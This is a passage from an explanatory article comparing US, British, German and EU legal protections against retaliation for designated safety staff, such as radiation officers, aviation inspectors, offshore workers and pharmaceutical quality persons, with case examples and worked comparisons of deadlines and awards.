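The aviation statute, 49 U.S.C. 42121, covers airlines, aircraft manufacturers, and their contractors and suppliers, according to the text in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*. It applies only to domestic cases. In a ruling summarised by the Department of Labor, the department's Administrative Review Board applied this limit by looking mainly at the employment relationship rather than at the effect on air safety. A mechanic who works abroad for an American airline may therefore have no claim, even if the aircraft he raised concerns about flies to the United States.

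The statutes treat refusals differently. The nuclear statute expressly protects an employee who refuses to take part in an unlawful practice, but only if she has "identified the alleged illegality to the employer". The safety manager should therefore tell the company which radiation rule the sticking shutter would break. If she says only that she is uncomfortable with the camera, the company can argue that she did not meet this condition.

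The aviation statute protects people who give their employer or the government information about a violation, and doesn't mention refusals. According to the Teamsters' *Whistleblower Protection for Employees in the Aviation Industry*, the Secretary of Labor nevertheless reads it as protecting a refusal to work when the employee reasonably believes that conditions are unsafe and a responsible official has not adequately explained why they are safe. An ODA unit member who withholds a signature and emails the reason to her manager has a stronger claim than one who just leaves the form unsigned, because the email is itself a report.

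A dismissed safety person has 180 days to file a complaint under the nuclear statute. Congress originally allowed 30, according to the Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851*. The aviation deadline is 90 days. Courts usually count from the day the employer announces the decision, so someone who learns in February that she will lose her job in March should count from February.

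OSHA is supposed to finish a nuclear investigation within 30 days and an aviation investigation within 60. Either side can then ask for a full hearing before a Labor Department administrative law judge and appeal the judge's decision to the department's review board. The loser there can go to a federal appeals court.

An aviation worker can get her job back much earlier in this process than a nuclear worker can. If OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, it must order the company to reinstate her, and the company's objections don't suspend the reinstatement. A nuclear worker has to wait until a judge has held a hearing and recommended a decision in her favour.

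A nuclear worker can start her case again in a federal district court if the department hasn't issued a final decision within a year and she hasn't caused the delay in bad faith. The aviation statute doesn't give workers this option.

Under both statutes, an employee who wins is reinstated and receives back pay and her reasonable legal costs. She can also get compensatory damages for harm such as distress or damage to her reputation, but the statutes don't provide for punitive damages. If OSHA considers an aviation complaint frivolous or made in bad faith, she can be ordered to pay up to $1,000 towards the employer's legal fees.

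### How much must the refusal have mattered?

Both statutes use the contributing-factor test, which requires an employee to show only that protected activity played some part in the employer's decision. She can show this with circumstantial evidence, for example that the company praised her in January, learned of her refusal in February and dismissed her in March.

The company can still win if it proves by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her even without the refusal. This is a heavier burden than the usual civil standard, which only requires a party to show that its account is more likely true than not. If a judge thinks there is a 55 percent chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway, the company loses.

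The best evidence for this defence is how the company treated people who never raised a concern. The Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* describes *Smith v. Duke Energy Carolinas*, in which an employee had failed to keep accurate fire-watch logs. The company could show that it had stressed honesty in these logs and had disciplined coworkers in the same way. A member of the review board was more sceptical of the company's view that it could no longer trust the employee, and called such judgements inherently ambiguous. The company in the camera example has given a similar reason, and would need evidence beyond the manager's word to support it.

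In 2024, the Supreme Court considered whether employees must also prove a hostile motive. Trevor Murray was a research strategist at the bank UBS, and financial rules required him to certify that his reports were independent and reflected his own views. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), two leaders of a trading desk pressed him to make his reports more favourable to their business. His supervisor told him to write what the business wanted. UBS later dismissed him despite a strong recent performance review.

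Murray's job was like a designated safety person's because the law required his personal certificate and colleagues wanted him to give it for commercial reasons. He sued under a financial whistleblowing law that uses the aviation statute's burden of proof. The Supreme Court unanimously held that he didn't have to prove "retaliatory intent", by which it meant something like animus. So a manager who likes an inspector can still break the law by removing her because her reports upset the production team.

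But Murray lost his award on a different point. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. In February 2025, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in Manhattan, ruled that this definition was too broad because the protected activity must actually cause the dismissal or help to cause it. The ruling overturned a $903,300 verdict and a $1.77 million award for legal bills, Insurance Journal reported.

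Murray appealed again, and in his petition to the Supreme Court (2025) he counted eight federal appeals courts that used the broader definition. The justices declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, so the disagreement remains. An aviation worker can appeal either where the retaliation happened or where she lived at the time, and her choice may affect which definition applies.

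The difference between the two definitions matters less when the company keeps good records. In the earlier furlough example, the manager's deduction took the engineer from 74 points to below the cut-off of 71, so her refusal contributed under either definition.

Now suppose the cut-off was 76, so that she would have been below it even with her original score. Under the broader definition, she could argue that a lower mark tends to affect a furlough decision. The company would then have to prove that it would have furloughed her anyway, which it could do with the score sheet. Under the narrower definition, her case would fail before the company had to prove anything.

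If the only record is a manager's recollection of why he chose the engineer, with no score sheet, the definition can decide the case. The lack of records hurts the company under the broader definition, because the company then has to meet the heavier burden, but it hurts the engineer under the narrower one.

### Winning can take years

Ameristar Airways fired Thomas Clemmons, its director of operations, in 2003 after he raised air safety concerns. He won before the Department of Labor. In 2011, eight years after his dismissal, a federal appeals court upheld the finding of retaliation but returned the question of back pay for further review. The law required airlines to have someone in his post, but this helped him only indirectly. He still had to prove retaliation in the same way as a mechanic or a flight attendant.

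Karlene Petitt, a pilot at Delta Air Lines, kept her job but lost the right to fly for a time. In January 2016, she gave senior managers a long report on safety at the airline. Delta then sent her for a psychiatric examination, and the doctor's diagnosis of bipolar disorder grounded her. Other doctors disagreed. In December 2020, an administrative law judge found that Delta had retaliated against her and awarded her $500,000 in damages. The review board upheld the finding of retaliation in 2022.

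Petitt's case shows that the aviation statute covers retaliation other than dismissal. A medical referral is hard to challenge at the time because airlines must keep unfit pilots out of the cockpit, so a manager can present the referral as a safety measure. Few people could pay a lawyer for almost five years to prove otherwise, even with a right to recover the cost afterwards.

Investigations alone often exceed the statutory limits. According to the Department of Labor, OSHA's open whistleblower cases were on average 151 days old in the 2025 fiscal year, down from more than 180 the year before. This average covers all the whistleblower laws that OSHA enforces, and it understates the full length of an investigation because the cases were still open.

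The department's budget request for the 2027 financial year would move retaliation complaints under 24 statutes, including the aviation and nuclear ones, from OSHA to a new Office of Civil Rights. OSHA would keep complaints under the main workplace safety law. The department argues that the other statutes, which account for about 30 percent of complaints, have slowed OSHA's work. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* reports doubts about the plan. The safety manager could have claims under both the workplace safety law and the nuclear statute, and might then have to deal with two offices about the same dismissal.

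### Employees designated for safety work in Britain and the EU

The EU's framework directive on workplace safety, Directive 89/391/EEC, requires employers to designate one or more workers to help protect their colleagues from occupational risks. Under Article 7(2), the employer may not place these workers "at any disadvantage" because of that work. The directive leaves the consequences of a breach to each member state, so the value of the protection depends on national law.

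Britain wrote this protection into section 100(1)(a) of the Employment Rights Act 1996 and kept it after leaving the EU. If an employer designates an employee to prevent or reduce "risks to health and safety at work", it may not dismiss them for doing that work or proposing to do it. Such a dismissal is automatically unfair, so the employer cannot argue that it acted reasonably. An employee can claim from the first day of the job, and the compensation has no upper limit.

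The American statutes focus on what an employee reported or refused. Section 100(1)(a) protects an employee for doing the safety work her employer assigned, including routine checks and arguments that would not normally be called whistleblowing. But that work must concern risks at work. The safety manager is covered because the camera could harm its crew, whereas a QP who rejects a medicine to protect patients would usually have to rely on whistleblowing law.

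A British tribunal must find that the safety work was the reason for the dismissal, or the principal reason if there were several. This is harder to prove than what the American test requires. If a manager dismissed a safety person partly because of her safety work but mainly because she had falsified her expenses, she would lose in Britain. In the United States, she could still get past the first stage, and the company would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her over the expenses alone.

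*Sinclair v Trackwork* tested whether an employer can avoid liability by blaming the friction that safety work causes. Mr Sinclair worked for a railway maintenance company, which told him to introduce a new safety procedure but didn't tell his colleagues it had done so. They complained that he was overcautious, and the company dismissed him because of the friction. An employment tribunal rejected his claim because it found that the friction, not the safety work, was the reason for his dismissal.

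The Employment Appeal Tribunal disagreed. Safety work often annoys people, and section 100(1)(a) would offer almost no protection if employers could dismiss someone for annoying colleagues by doing it properly. An employer can still dismiss a designated employee whose conduct goes well beyond the task, for example if he makes malicious accusations, but not because colleagues feel ordinary resentment about a delayed job.

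British whistleblowing law gives less protection on this point. Simone Kong, head of financial audit at Gulf International Bank, criticised a legal agreement and questioned a colleague's competence over it. The bank dismissed her, and in 2022 the Court of Appeal accepted that it had done so because of how she treated the colleague, not because of her concerns about the agreement. Many safety staff find problems in other people's work, so their employers are likely to make the same argument. The safety manager would be better off claiming under section 100(1)(a) than relying on whistleblowing law alone.

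She can also apply for interim relief, a tribunal order that keeps her contract or pay running until the full hearing. She must apply within seven days of the dismissal. The tribunal holds a short hearing, usually on documents and written statements, and decides whether she is likely to win. Judges have interpreted "likely" as "a pretty good chance", which is more than 51 percent.

If she wins interim relief, the tribunal asks whether the company will take her back. A company that refuses must keep paying her until the case ends, and she doesn't have to repay the money if she loses. This strengthens her bargaining position, because the company can no longer save money by delaying the case while she runs out of savings.

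However, she has only a week to gather enough evidence, and the company has probably just cut off her email. A safety manager who expects trouble should therefore keep a lawful record of her refusals as she makes them. If her claim depends on documents that the company will disclose only later, the tribunal is unlikely to grant interim relief, even if she would win at the full hearing.

From 1 January 2027, the Employment Rights Act 2025 reduces the service an employee needs to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim from two years to six months, and removes the limit on compensation for such a claim. Safety claims under section 100(1)(a) already had no service requirement or limit, but the change still helps the safety manager because she can bring an ordinary claim as well. In that claim, the company has to show a fair reason for dismissing her. If the tribunal decides that her safety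 work wasn't the main reason, she may still win full compensation because the company's procedure was unfair.

The Act also extends the time for bringing most tribunal claims from three months to six. The government planned to make this change no earlier than October 2026. The seven-day limit for requesting interim relief stays the same, so the extra time doesn't help an employee who needs an income during the case.

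### German officers with special dismissal protection

German companies that use significant radiation sources must appoint a radiation protection officer. Under section 70 of the Radiation Protection Act (*Strahlenschutzgesetz*), the company may not obstruct the officer or penalise her for doing her job. If she is also its employee, the company can dismiss her only if the facts would justify immediate dismissal for serious cause, such as theft or deliberately falsified radiation readings.

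This means the officer doesn't have to prove the manager's motive, which is the hardest part of an American or British case. The company has to prove the serious cause, and it must act within two weeks of learning the facts, so it can't wait until her next refusal to dismiss her for an old mistake it already knew about. A general breakdown of trust, or a colleague's complaint that she is difficult, will rarely be serious enough.

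The protection also covers dismissals made as part of a reorganisation. German courts have tested this for data protection officers, who have similar protection under a different law. In 2018, Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer because it was restructuring and wanted to outsource her work. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that European law allowed Germany to protect data protection officers even against dismissals unrelated to how they did their job, as long as the protection didn't undermine the aims of EU data protection law. Germany's Federal Labour Court then ruled that the dismissal was invalid.

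A company might try to avoid the protection by ending her appointment first and dismissing her as an ordinary employee a month later. Section 70 therefore continues the dismissal protection for a year after the appointment ends. But it protects her employment more firmly than her appointment. The company may be able to move her to another job at the same salary and give the role to somebody else, which would end her authority over the camera. She would then have to show that the company did this to penalise her.

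The protection also makes it harder to remove an officer who is bad at the job. A careless officer can do as much harm as one who is afraid of being dismissed, and her employer may have to keep paying her even after finding someone better. German law partly addresses this by letting the supervisory authority refuse to recognise an officer who lacks the necessary expertise or reliability. The authority then decides whether she is fit for the job, rather than a manager whose equipment she refused to release.

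A company can appoint an outside specialist as its radiation protection officer. The ban on dismissal protects only the company's own employees, so an outsider's protection depends on their service contract. Strong protection for employees therefore gives a company a reason to hire an outsider if it doesn't want its officer to refuse its requests.

### The same dismissal under each law

The table shows how these laws would apply to the safety manager dismissed on 1 March. For the aviation row, we assume that she worked for an airline and that what she refused to release was an aircraft, not a camera. For the German row, we assume that she was the company's radiation protection officer.

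| Law | Last day to act | Who must prove what | Pay while she waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear statute | 28 August | She must show that the refusal contributed; the company must then show that it would have dismissed her anyway | None until a judge recommends a decision in her favour |
| US aviation statute | 30 May | The same | None until OSHA finds in her favour |
| UK, section 100(1)(a) | 8 March for interim relief; 31 May for the claim, or 31 August under the six-month limit | The tribunal must find that safety work was the main reason | Full pay if she wins interim relief |
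| Germany, section 70 | 22 March | The company must prove serious cause | Usually none until a court rules in her favour |

The strongest protections have the shortest deadlines. A German employee has three weeks from receiving written notice to go to the labour court. If she misses this deadline, the dismissal normally becomes valid, however weak the company's reasons were. A British employee has to apply for interim relief within a week of dismissal. An American nuclear worker has almost six months to file a complaint, but has to prove more and will usually go without pay for longer.

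To compare the awards, suppose she earned 100,000 a year in the local currency and had worked for the company for six years. She is unemployed for 12 months and then finds a job that pays 80,000. The case ends 18 months after the dismissal. The comparison leaves out tax, interest, pensions and unemployment benefits.

She would have earned 150,000 from the company in those 18 months. She earned 40,000 from her new job in the last six of them, so her loss is 110,000.

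In the United States, she would receive that $110,000 and could return to her job. If the judge added $25,000 for distress, the total would be $135,000. The company would also pay her reasonable legal costs, which could easily exceed the award.

In Britain, tribunals can order a company to take an employee back, but they seldom do, so her award would normally include future losses. If the tribunal expected her to earn £20,000 a year less for another two years, it would add £40,000. A designated safety employee is also entitled to a minimum basic award, about £9,200 at 2026 rates. The total would be roughly £159,000. Unfair dismissal awards don't cover distress, and each side usually pays its own lawyers.

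The limit on ordinary claims in 2026 would have capped her compensation for lost earnings at a year's pay, £100,000. The lack of a limit on safety claims is therefore worth £50,000 to her. It would be worth nothing to someone who found an equally good job within a few months.

In Germany, the court would rule that her employment had never ended. The company would owe her €110,000 in back pay, and she would still have a job paying €100,000 a year. If a dismissal without notice is invalid, only the employee can ask the court to end the employment in return for a payment.

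This gives her a strong position to negotiate severance if she would rather leave. A common rule of thumb in German settlements is half a month's salary for each year of service, which would be €25,000 for her. But she could reasonably ask for several times €25,000, because the company can't give her ordinary notice and would otherwise have to keep paying her €8,333 a month.

The main financial loss is the same in all three countries. A dismissed safety person's chance of proving her case and her income until the hearing matter more than the formula for the award. Even if she is entitled to $135,000, the money is worth much less to her if she has to sell her house before the hearing.

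Real awards can be far smaller than the one in the example. In April 2026, OSHA ordered a New Mexico company to pay more than $35,000 in damages to a pipeline inspector it had fired for reporting safety violations, and the inspector got the job back (Occupational Health & Safety, *Pipeline Inspector Reinstated After Retaliation Filing*, 2026). That case came under a separate statute for pipelines.

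### How American complaints end

Few aviation or nuclear workers win a formal finding from OSHA. The table adds up OSHA's determinations from October 2017 through September 2023. As of May 2026, OSHA's statistics page had no newer breakdown by statute.

| Outcome | Aviation | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found that the complaint had merit | 13 (3%) | 2 (1%) |
| Settled | 81 (17%) | 43 (27%) |
| Dismissed | 330 (68%) | 91 (57%) |
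| Withdrawn | 60 (12%) | 17 (11%) |
| Taken to federal court | 0 | 6 (4%) |
| Total | 484 | 159 |

OSHA upheld no nuclear complaints in the last four of those years. In the final year, it upheld 2 of 66 aviation complaints and none of 16 nuclear ones.

Nuclear workers nonetheless did better overall if a settlement counts as a good result. About 28 percent of them settled or won a finding, compared with 19 percent of aviation workers. Nuclear workers' right to go to federal court after a year may give companies an extra reason to settle. But there were few nuclear cases, and the two groups may bring different kinds of complaint, so the difference doesn't prove that the nuclear statute works better.

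OSHA dismisses most of the whistleblower complaints it handles, of all kinds, and the share has grown. It dismissed 51 percent in the 2014 financial year, according to Safety News Alert's *More companies in violation of whistleblower laws half of complaints dismissed*, and 59 percent in 2023.

An employee whose complaint OSHA dismisses can ask for a hearing, where a judge considers the evidence afresh. OSHA's table doesn't follow complaints to that stage, so it misses cases in which the employee or the company lost the investigation but later won at a hearing or on appeal.

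Aviation and nuclear complaints have fallen sharply. OSHA's *Data and Statistics for FY16 to FY21* lists 106 aviation cases and 53 nuclear cases taken on in the 2017 financial year. In 2023, OSHA took on 64 aviation cases and 13 nuclear ones. The total for all its whistleblower laws hardly changed over the same period, so workers in general didn't stop using OSHA. Companies may have retaliated less, or reactor closures may have left fewer people to complain. Workers may also have learned how rarely OSHA upholds these complaints and decided not to file.

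None of these figures separates designated safety persons from other employees, so a radiation safety officer and a cleaner at the same plant would fall in the same category. The officer might do better than the cleaner because her written duties make it easy to show that the company knew about her concern, or worse because, as a senior employee, she has made more decisions that the company can criticise.

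### What a settlement can mean

Settlements make the success rate hard to calculate because they remove some of the strongest complaints before OSHA decides them. Suppose 20 of 100 complaints have strong evidence. The companies settle 18 of these, and OSHA upholds the other two and dismisses the 80 weak ones. OSHA has then upheld only 2 percent of all complaints, although everyone with strong evidence got either a settlement or a favorable decision.

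Companies also settle weak complaints. If a lawyer would charge $100,000 to fight a case, a company may pay $10,000 to end it, even if it did nothing wrong. Adding settlements to merit findings would overstate how many workers had a good claim. The true share may lie between the two rates, but OSHA's table is not enough to calculate it.

The word "settled" also doesn't show how much the employee received. In the American example, the employee's lawyer charges nothing if she loses, so a 25 percent chance of winning the $135,000 award would be worth $33,750 to her on average.

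The company's expected cost is much larger, at $158,750. It will spend $100,000 on its own lawyers whatever happens, and it has a 25 percent chance of losing, in which case it will also pay her $135,000 and her lawyer $100,000.

If both sides care only about money, any payment between $33,750 and $158,750 would leave them better off than going to a hearing. She might accept a quarter of the full award because she has rent to pay, or hold out for more than the full award. OSHA would record either payment as a settlement. The calculation leaves out her job, which she might get back by winning, and the company's wish to avoid a public finding.

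The British figures have similar problems. The Ministry of Justice publishes outcomes for unfair dismissal as a whole, which doesn't show how designated safety employees fare. The average award for unfair dismissal was just under £14,000 in the year to March 2024, less than a tenth of the award in the example, partly because many claimants earn less or find new work sooner. The average also excludes private settlements, and an employer facing a large, well-documented safety claim has good reason to settle.

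German dismissal cases also commonly end in a settlement, often at a first hearing held within weeks. The employee typically leaves with a payment and a good reference. A radiation protection officer can get a larger payment than most employees because the company can't easily dismiss her. Once she accepts, though, the company can appoint someone else to decide whether the camera is safe.

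## Which safety persons have no effective protection?

Suppose the welder who smelled gas offshore stops a repair, the alarm proves false, and the next day the company tells the welder not to come back. The operator had to promise no reprisals, but the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, the statute behind the offshore rules, gives the welder no claim if the company breaks that promise.

Other federal laws help only with particular complaints. *Statement of Administration Policy* (Obama, 2010) acknowledges that some protect workers who report environmental or pipeline violations. The federal compensation law for offshore workers forbids employers to punish someone for claiming compensation after an injury. The welder would therefore have clearer protection when claiming compensation for burns from a gas fire than when trying to prevent the fire.

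### A platform inspector with no claim

Steve English had a job much like a designated safety person's. Wood Group, a contractor, paid him to work as a technician on a platform that W&T Offshore operated in the Gulf of Mexico. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana in *English v. Wood Group PSN, Inc. et al*, one of his main duties was to inspect the platform and complete monthly compliance reports for the offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE).

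English alleged that the fire and gas safety system was not fully working and that a valve in the well had missed its October 2013 inspection. He said he reported both problems to the operator and BSEE. BSEE investigated, and in February 2014 it tested the safety system. English alleged that his supervisor then told him he was no longer welcome on any W&T platform.

In 2015, the court assumed that all this was true and still dismissed English's case. Congress had passed no whistleblower law for platform workers, so the court applied the law of the nearest state, Louisiana, as the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act directs when federal law leaves a gap. Louisiana's whistleblower statute requires an actual violation of Louisiana law, but English had reported breaches of federal safety rules, which govern platforms outside the state. The judge expressed sympathy and wrote that the case "illustrates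 the need for legislative action".

The court also held that only the company that pays a worker counts as the employer under the Louisiana statute, so English couldn't sue W&T, which had allegedly banned him from its platforms.

State law may have become even less useful since then. In 2019, the Supreme Court held that state law does not apply offshore where federal law addresses the issue, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Supreme Court Reaffirms Primacy of Federal Law on Outer Continental Shelf* (2019). A company could now argue that the federal stop-work rule addresses reprisals and so excludes state law, even though the rule gives the worker no way to sue. The 2019 case didn't concern retaliation, so a court might reject the argument.

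### The 2010 bill

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers. One of them, Jason Anderson, had told his wife that he couldn't discuss his safety concerns while on the rig because "the walls are too thin".

In July, the House of Representatives voted 315 to 93, with 68 Republicans in favour, to pass a bill protecting offshore workers. The bill, printed in the Congressional Record as the *Offshore Oil and Gas Worker Whistleblower Protection Act of 2010* (2010), covered contractors as well as operators and protected workers who reported unsafe conditions, refused dangerous tasks or used stop-work authority. Its procedure resembled the aviation statute's, including the contributing-factor test and early reinstatement.

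John Kline, who led the Republican side in the debate, agreed that workers on the rigs needed clear protection, but objected that the bill had received no committee hearing and that nobody had established which existing laws applied. He said some people pointed to a 1983 agreement under which OSHA had kept authority over these workers' complaints. But the head of OSHA had testified in June that his agency had no regulatory or enforcement authority over rigs and platforms on the Outer Continental Shelf. The main workplace safety law names the Shelf, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herman v. Mallard Bay Drilling* explains that the law does not apply where another federal agency regulates the same working conditions.

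Kline had a point about haste. The majority introduced the bill on a Monday and the House passed it that Friday, with an apparent drafting error. The clause on what a worker had to prove listed every protected act except those in the last paragraph, which covered dangerous tasks and stop-work authority. A welder dismissed only for stopping a job might therefore have lost the case, even though the bill was meant to protect such workers. The Senate could have corrected the clause, but it never passed the bill.

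### The regulator says it lacks authority

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigates industrial accidents and recommends changes, but it can't make rules. In April 2016, it recommended that workers on each staffed offshore facility elect safety representatives who could issue enforceable stop-work orders. Under the recommendation, a representative could take an unresolved dispute to the regulator, much as a Norwegian safety delegate can. The Board also wanted an effective process for workers to seek redress for retaliation, including retaliation for stopping work.

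BSEE replied on 22 March 2017 that it did not believe it had the legal authority to do this, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. BSEE said that the Department of Labor normally dealt with retaliation and that the Coast Guard also had authority over offshore safety. In June, a BSEE official wrote that action was unlikely in the immediate future "given other priorities", according to Hilzenrath's *Whistleblowing Could Leave Oil Rig Workers at Risk* (2017).

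The Board voted three to one on 14 November 2017 to withdraw the recommendation. The majority accepted BSEE's view of its own powers and concluded that the Board had probably addressed the wrong agency. Energy Voice reported that the Board's chair, Vanessa Sutherland, asked Congress to clarify who was responsible. She had also questioned whether the investigation showed a strong causal link between the missing protections and the disaster.

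Rick Engler cast the dissenting vote. His *Position Statement on CSB Notation Item 2018-02* (Engler, 2017) proposed a simple correction in which the Board could ask the Interior Department, BSEE's parent, to seek any missing powers from Congress. Three other recommendations from the same investigation already contained similar wording.

Engler also cited a BSEE investigation of a fatal explosion on another Gulf platform in November 2012. Just before welding began, one worker asked the others whether they smelled gas, but nobody used stop-work authority. Several workers later told investigators that they feared being sent home if they kept complaining. This shows why written permission to stop work may not be enough, though it doesn't prove that a right to sue would have prevented the explosion.

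The evidence from the Deepwater Horizon was mixed, and Engler acknowledged that some of it suggested a healthy safety culture. He argued that even a few frightened workers would justify protection.

BSEE was probably right that it couldn't give workers a new right to sue, because that normally takes an act of Congress. Its case against requiring elected safety representatives was weaker, because it already required operators to consult their employees and had told the Board that requiring safety representatives fitted its existing authority "to some extent". The Board still withdrew the whole recommendation.

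Members of Congress have reintroduced the bill at least eight times since 2010, but no version has become law. Badesha, in *Whistleblower Protections for Oil and Gas Workers*, lists versions from 2011, 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2019, and ProPublica records two more, in 2022 and 2023. Representative Mark DeSaulnier introduced the latest version, the *Offshore Oil and Gas Worker Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on 27 July 2026. The tracking site PolicySoup (2026) lists it as referred to the House Committee on Education and Workforce. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

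### Workers on vessels

The welder's claim would be much stronger on an American ship. The Seaman's Protection Act covers anyone working in any capacity on a US-flagged or US-owned vessel, including cooks and independent contractors, according to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Seaman's Protection Act (SPA) Whistleblower Protection Provision*. A mobile drilling unit can count as a vessel, but a fixed platform can't.

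The Act protects people who report safety violations to the Coast Guard. It also protects those who refuse work they reasonably fear will cause serious injury, if they first asked the employer to correct the danger. OSHA interprets the Act as also covering complaints to a supervisor. A worker has 180 days to file a complaint and can win reinstatement, back pay and up to $250,000 in punitive damages.

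OSHA has used the Act against Bouchard Transportation, an oil transport company. After a barge explosion off Texas killed two workers in 2017, the agency found that Bouchard had retaliated against a seaman who cooperated with the Coast Guard, according to Magzter's *OSHA orders Bouchard to compensate fired whistleblower*.

But a floating rig can still fall outside the Act because of its ownership. The Deepwater Horizon was registered in the Marshall Islands and belonged to a group based in Switzerland. To use the Act as it now stands, a crew member would first have to show that the rig's owner counted as American.

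### Britain after Piper Alpha

An explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. The following year, Britain gave offshore workers the right to elect safety representatives. They can investigate complaints, inspect equipment and report unsafe activities to the regulator if managers don't act, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

The Offshore Safety (Protection Against Victimisation) Act 1992 barred employers from dismissing or otherwise penalising employees for acting as offshore safety representatives or members of safety committees. Parliament replaced it a year later with similar protection for employees in every industry, which is now in the Employment Rights Act 1996. A British representative who works on a fixed platform can therefore bring a claim, as can one who works on a ship.

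The British law has not removed workers' fear of reporting incidents. In a 2016 survey of 700 North Sea workers by the union Unite, which Engler cited, 38.5 percent said they had been unable to report an incident for fear of victimisation. The union had an interest in the result, and worried workers may have been more likely to answer. But contractors do much of the work offshore, and an operator can tell a contractor that it doesn't want a particular worker back. The worker may then have a claim against the contractor, though it is harder to bring one against the operator that made the decision.

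### Quality staff at American drug factories

American drug law has a similar gap. No federal retaliation provision specifically protects the people who work in a drug maker's quality control unit, such as an analyst who rejects a contaminated cancer drug. Food company employees who are punished for reporting contaminated food can complain to OSHA under the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011.

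The analyst may have protection under other laws that do not depend on her role in approving medicines. Some states, including New Jersey, have broad whistleblower laws. If her employer is a listed company and the problem amounts to fraud on its shareholders, she may also have a claim under federal financial law.

In 2002, GlaxoSmithKline sent Cheryl Eckard, a quality assurance manager, to its factory in Cidra, Puerto Rico, to help correct problems that the FDA had identified in a warning letter. She found more problems, including different drugs mixed in the same bottles and a contaminated water system. She recommended that the company stop shipping products from Cidra, halt production for two weeks to investigate, and tell the FDA about the mix-ups, but she had no power to order any of these steps.

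The company dismissed her in 2003 and called the dismissal a redundancy. She took her concerns to the FDA and, in 2004, sued under the False Claims Act. This law lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when someone has obtained public money by fraud. She argued that government health programmes had paid for drugs that lacked the quality the company claimed.

In October 2010, GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $750 million, and a subsidiary pleaded guilty to distributing adulterated drugs. The civil part of the settlement was $600 million, of which about $436 million went to the federal government. Eckard received about $96 million, or 22 percent of the federal share. When the government joins such a case, the person who brought it normally gets 15 to 25 percent.

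Her award was much larger than anything available under the nuclear or aviation statutes, but it was a share of the money recovered for fraud, not compensation for losing her job. If the company had followed her advice in 2002 and stopped shipping defective drugs, the government would have bought fewer of them and her share would have been smaller. A quality manager who blocks every bad batch cannot win such an award, because there is no fraud to sue over.

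The False Claims Act has a separate retaliation provision, which offers reinstatement and double back pay. It covers employees who try to stop fraud on the government, even if they never bring a fraud case. But an employee who objects only that a batch is unsafe may not be covered, because she needs to connect the batch to a false claim for public money.

That connection can be hard to prove. In *Rostholder v. Omnicare* (2014), a company had repackaged drugs in a building where it also handled penicillin, allegedly breaking manufacturing rules. A federal appeals court rejected the fraud claim because Medicare and Medicaid did not make compliance with those rules a condition of payment. Eckard's case settled, so no court decided whether her theory would have succeeded.

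Kenneth Abbott lost his job after warning that BP didn't have proper engineering drawings for its Atlantis offshore platform. BP's ombudsman, a former federal judge, supported his concern. Abbott sued under the False Claims Act, but the Interior Department investigated and let the platform continue operating. He lost in 2017, when a federal appeals court treated that decision as strong evidence that the alleged violations didn't matter to the government in the way the Act requires.

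### Contract QPs and other contractors

A Qualified Person (QP) who works as a contractor has the same duty to refuse to certify a bad batch as an employee but less protection. In Britain, only employees can claim unfair dismissal, so section 100(1)(a) of the Employment Rights Act 1996 doesn't cover a self-employed safety specialist.

Whistleblowing law covers a wider group called "workers". A contractor usually counts as a worker if she has agreed to do the job personally and the company isn't simply her client or customer. In *Hospital Medical Group v Westwood* (2012), a family doctor also performed hair transplants for a private clinic. The Court of Appeal held that he was a worker because the clinic had made him an integral part of its business, even though he was self-employed. The case didn't concern whistleblowing, but it depended on the same definition of "worker".

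By that reasoning, a QP who spends three days a week at one factory and appears on its organisation chart has a good argument that she is a worker. If a consultant certifies occasional batches for eight small importers, they are probably her clients. Any of them could stop using her after she refuses to certify a batch, and she would have difficulty bringing a claim.

EU law protects the consultant better. The 2019 whistleblowing directive covers self-employed people who report breaches of certain EU rules, including those on medicines, and counts early cancellation of a service contract as retaliation. The directive protects reporting but not refusal, so a contract QP who refuses a batch should also report the breach, either through the company's whistleblowing channel or to the authority.

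People who work through another company face the same problem English had with W&T, because the company that wants them removed doesn't employ them. American nuclear and aviation law reduces this problem by covering contractors' employees, and British whistleblowing law does so by sometimes treating both companies as employers. In *McTigue v University Hospitals Bristol* (2016), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a nurse supplied by an agency could claim against the hospital if it had substantially determined the terms of her work, even if the agency had done so too.

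### Company directors

A safety person who is promoted to the board can gain influence but become less secure. In Britain, a director who works full time under a service contract is usually also an employee and keeps an employee's rights, but shareholders can still remove her from the board by a simple majority vote. A non-executive director, who attends board meetings but doesn't run the business, is usually neither an employee nor a worker.

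A tribunal held that whistleblowing law did not cover Nigel MacLennan, an unpaid trustee whose charity expelled him after he raised concerns about how it was run. In *MacLennan v British Psychological Society* (2024), the Employment Appeal Tribunal sent the case back for the tribunal to consider whether human rights law required a broader interpretation. A director who chairs a company's safety committee is in a comparable position and could make the same argument, but can't rely on winning it.

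The EU's whistleblowing directive expressly covers members of management and supervisory bodies, including non-executives. This matters for the French responsible pharmacist, whom the board may be able to remove. The pharmacist's letter to the regulator could support a whistleblowing claim if it reports a breach of the law, but a disagreement over how to apply the rules isn't always a breach.

### When reporting problems is the job

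An employer may argue that a safety manager who reported a fault wasn't blowing the whistle, because she was only doing her job. If courts accept this, the people a company appoints to find problems can have less protection than colleagues who notice them by chance.

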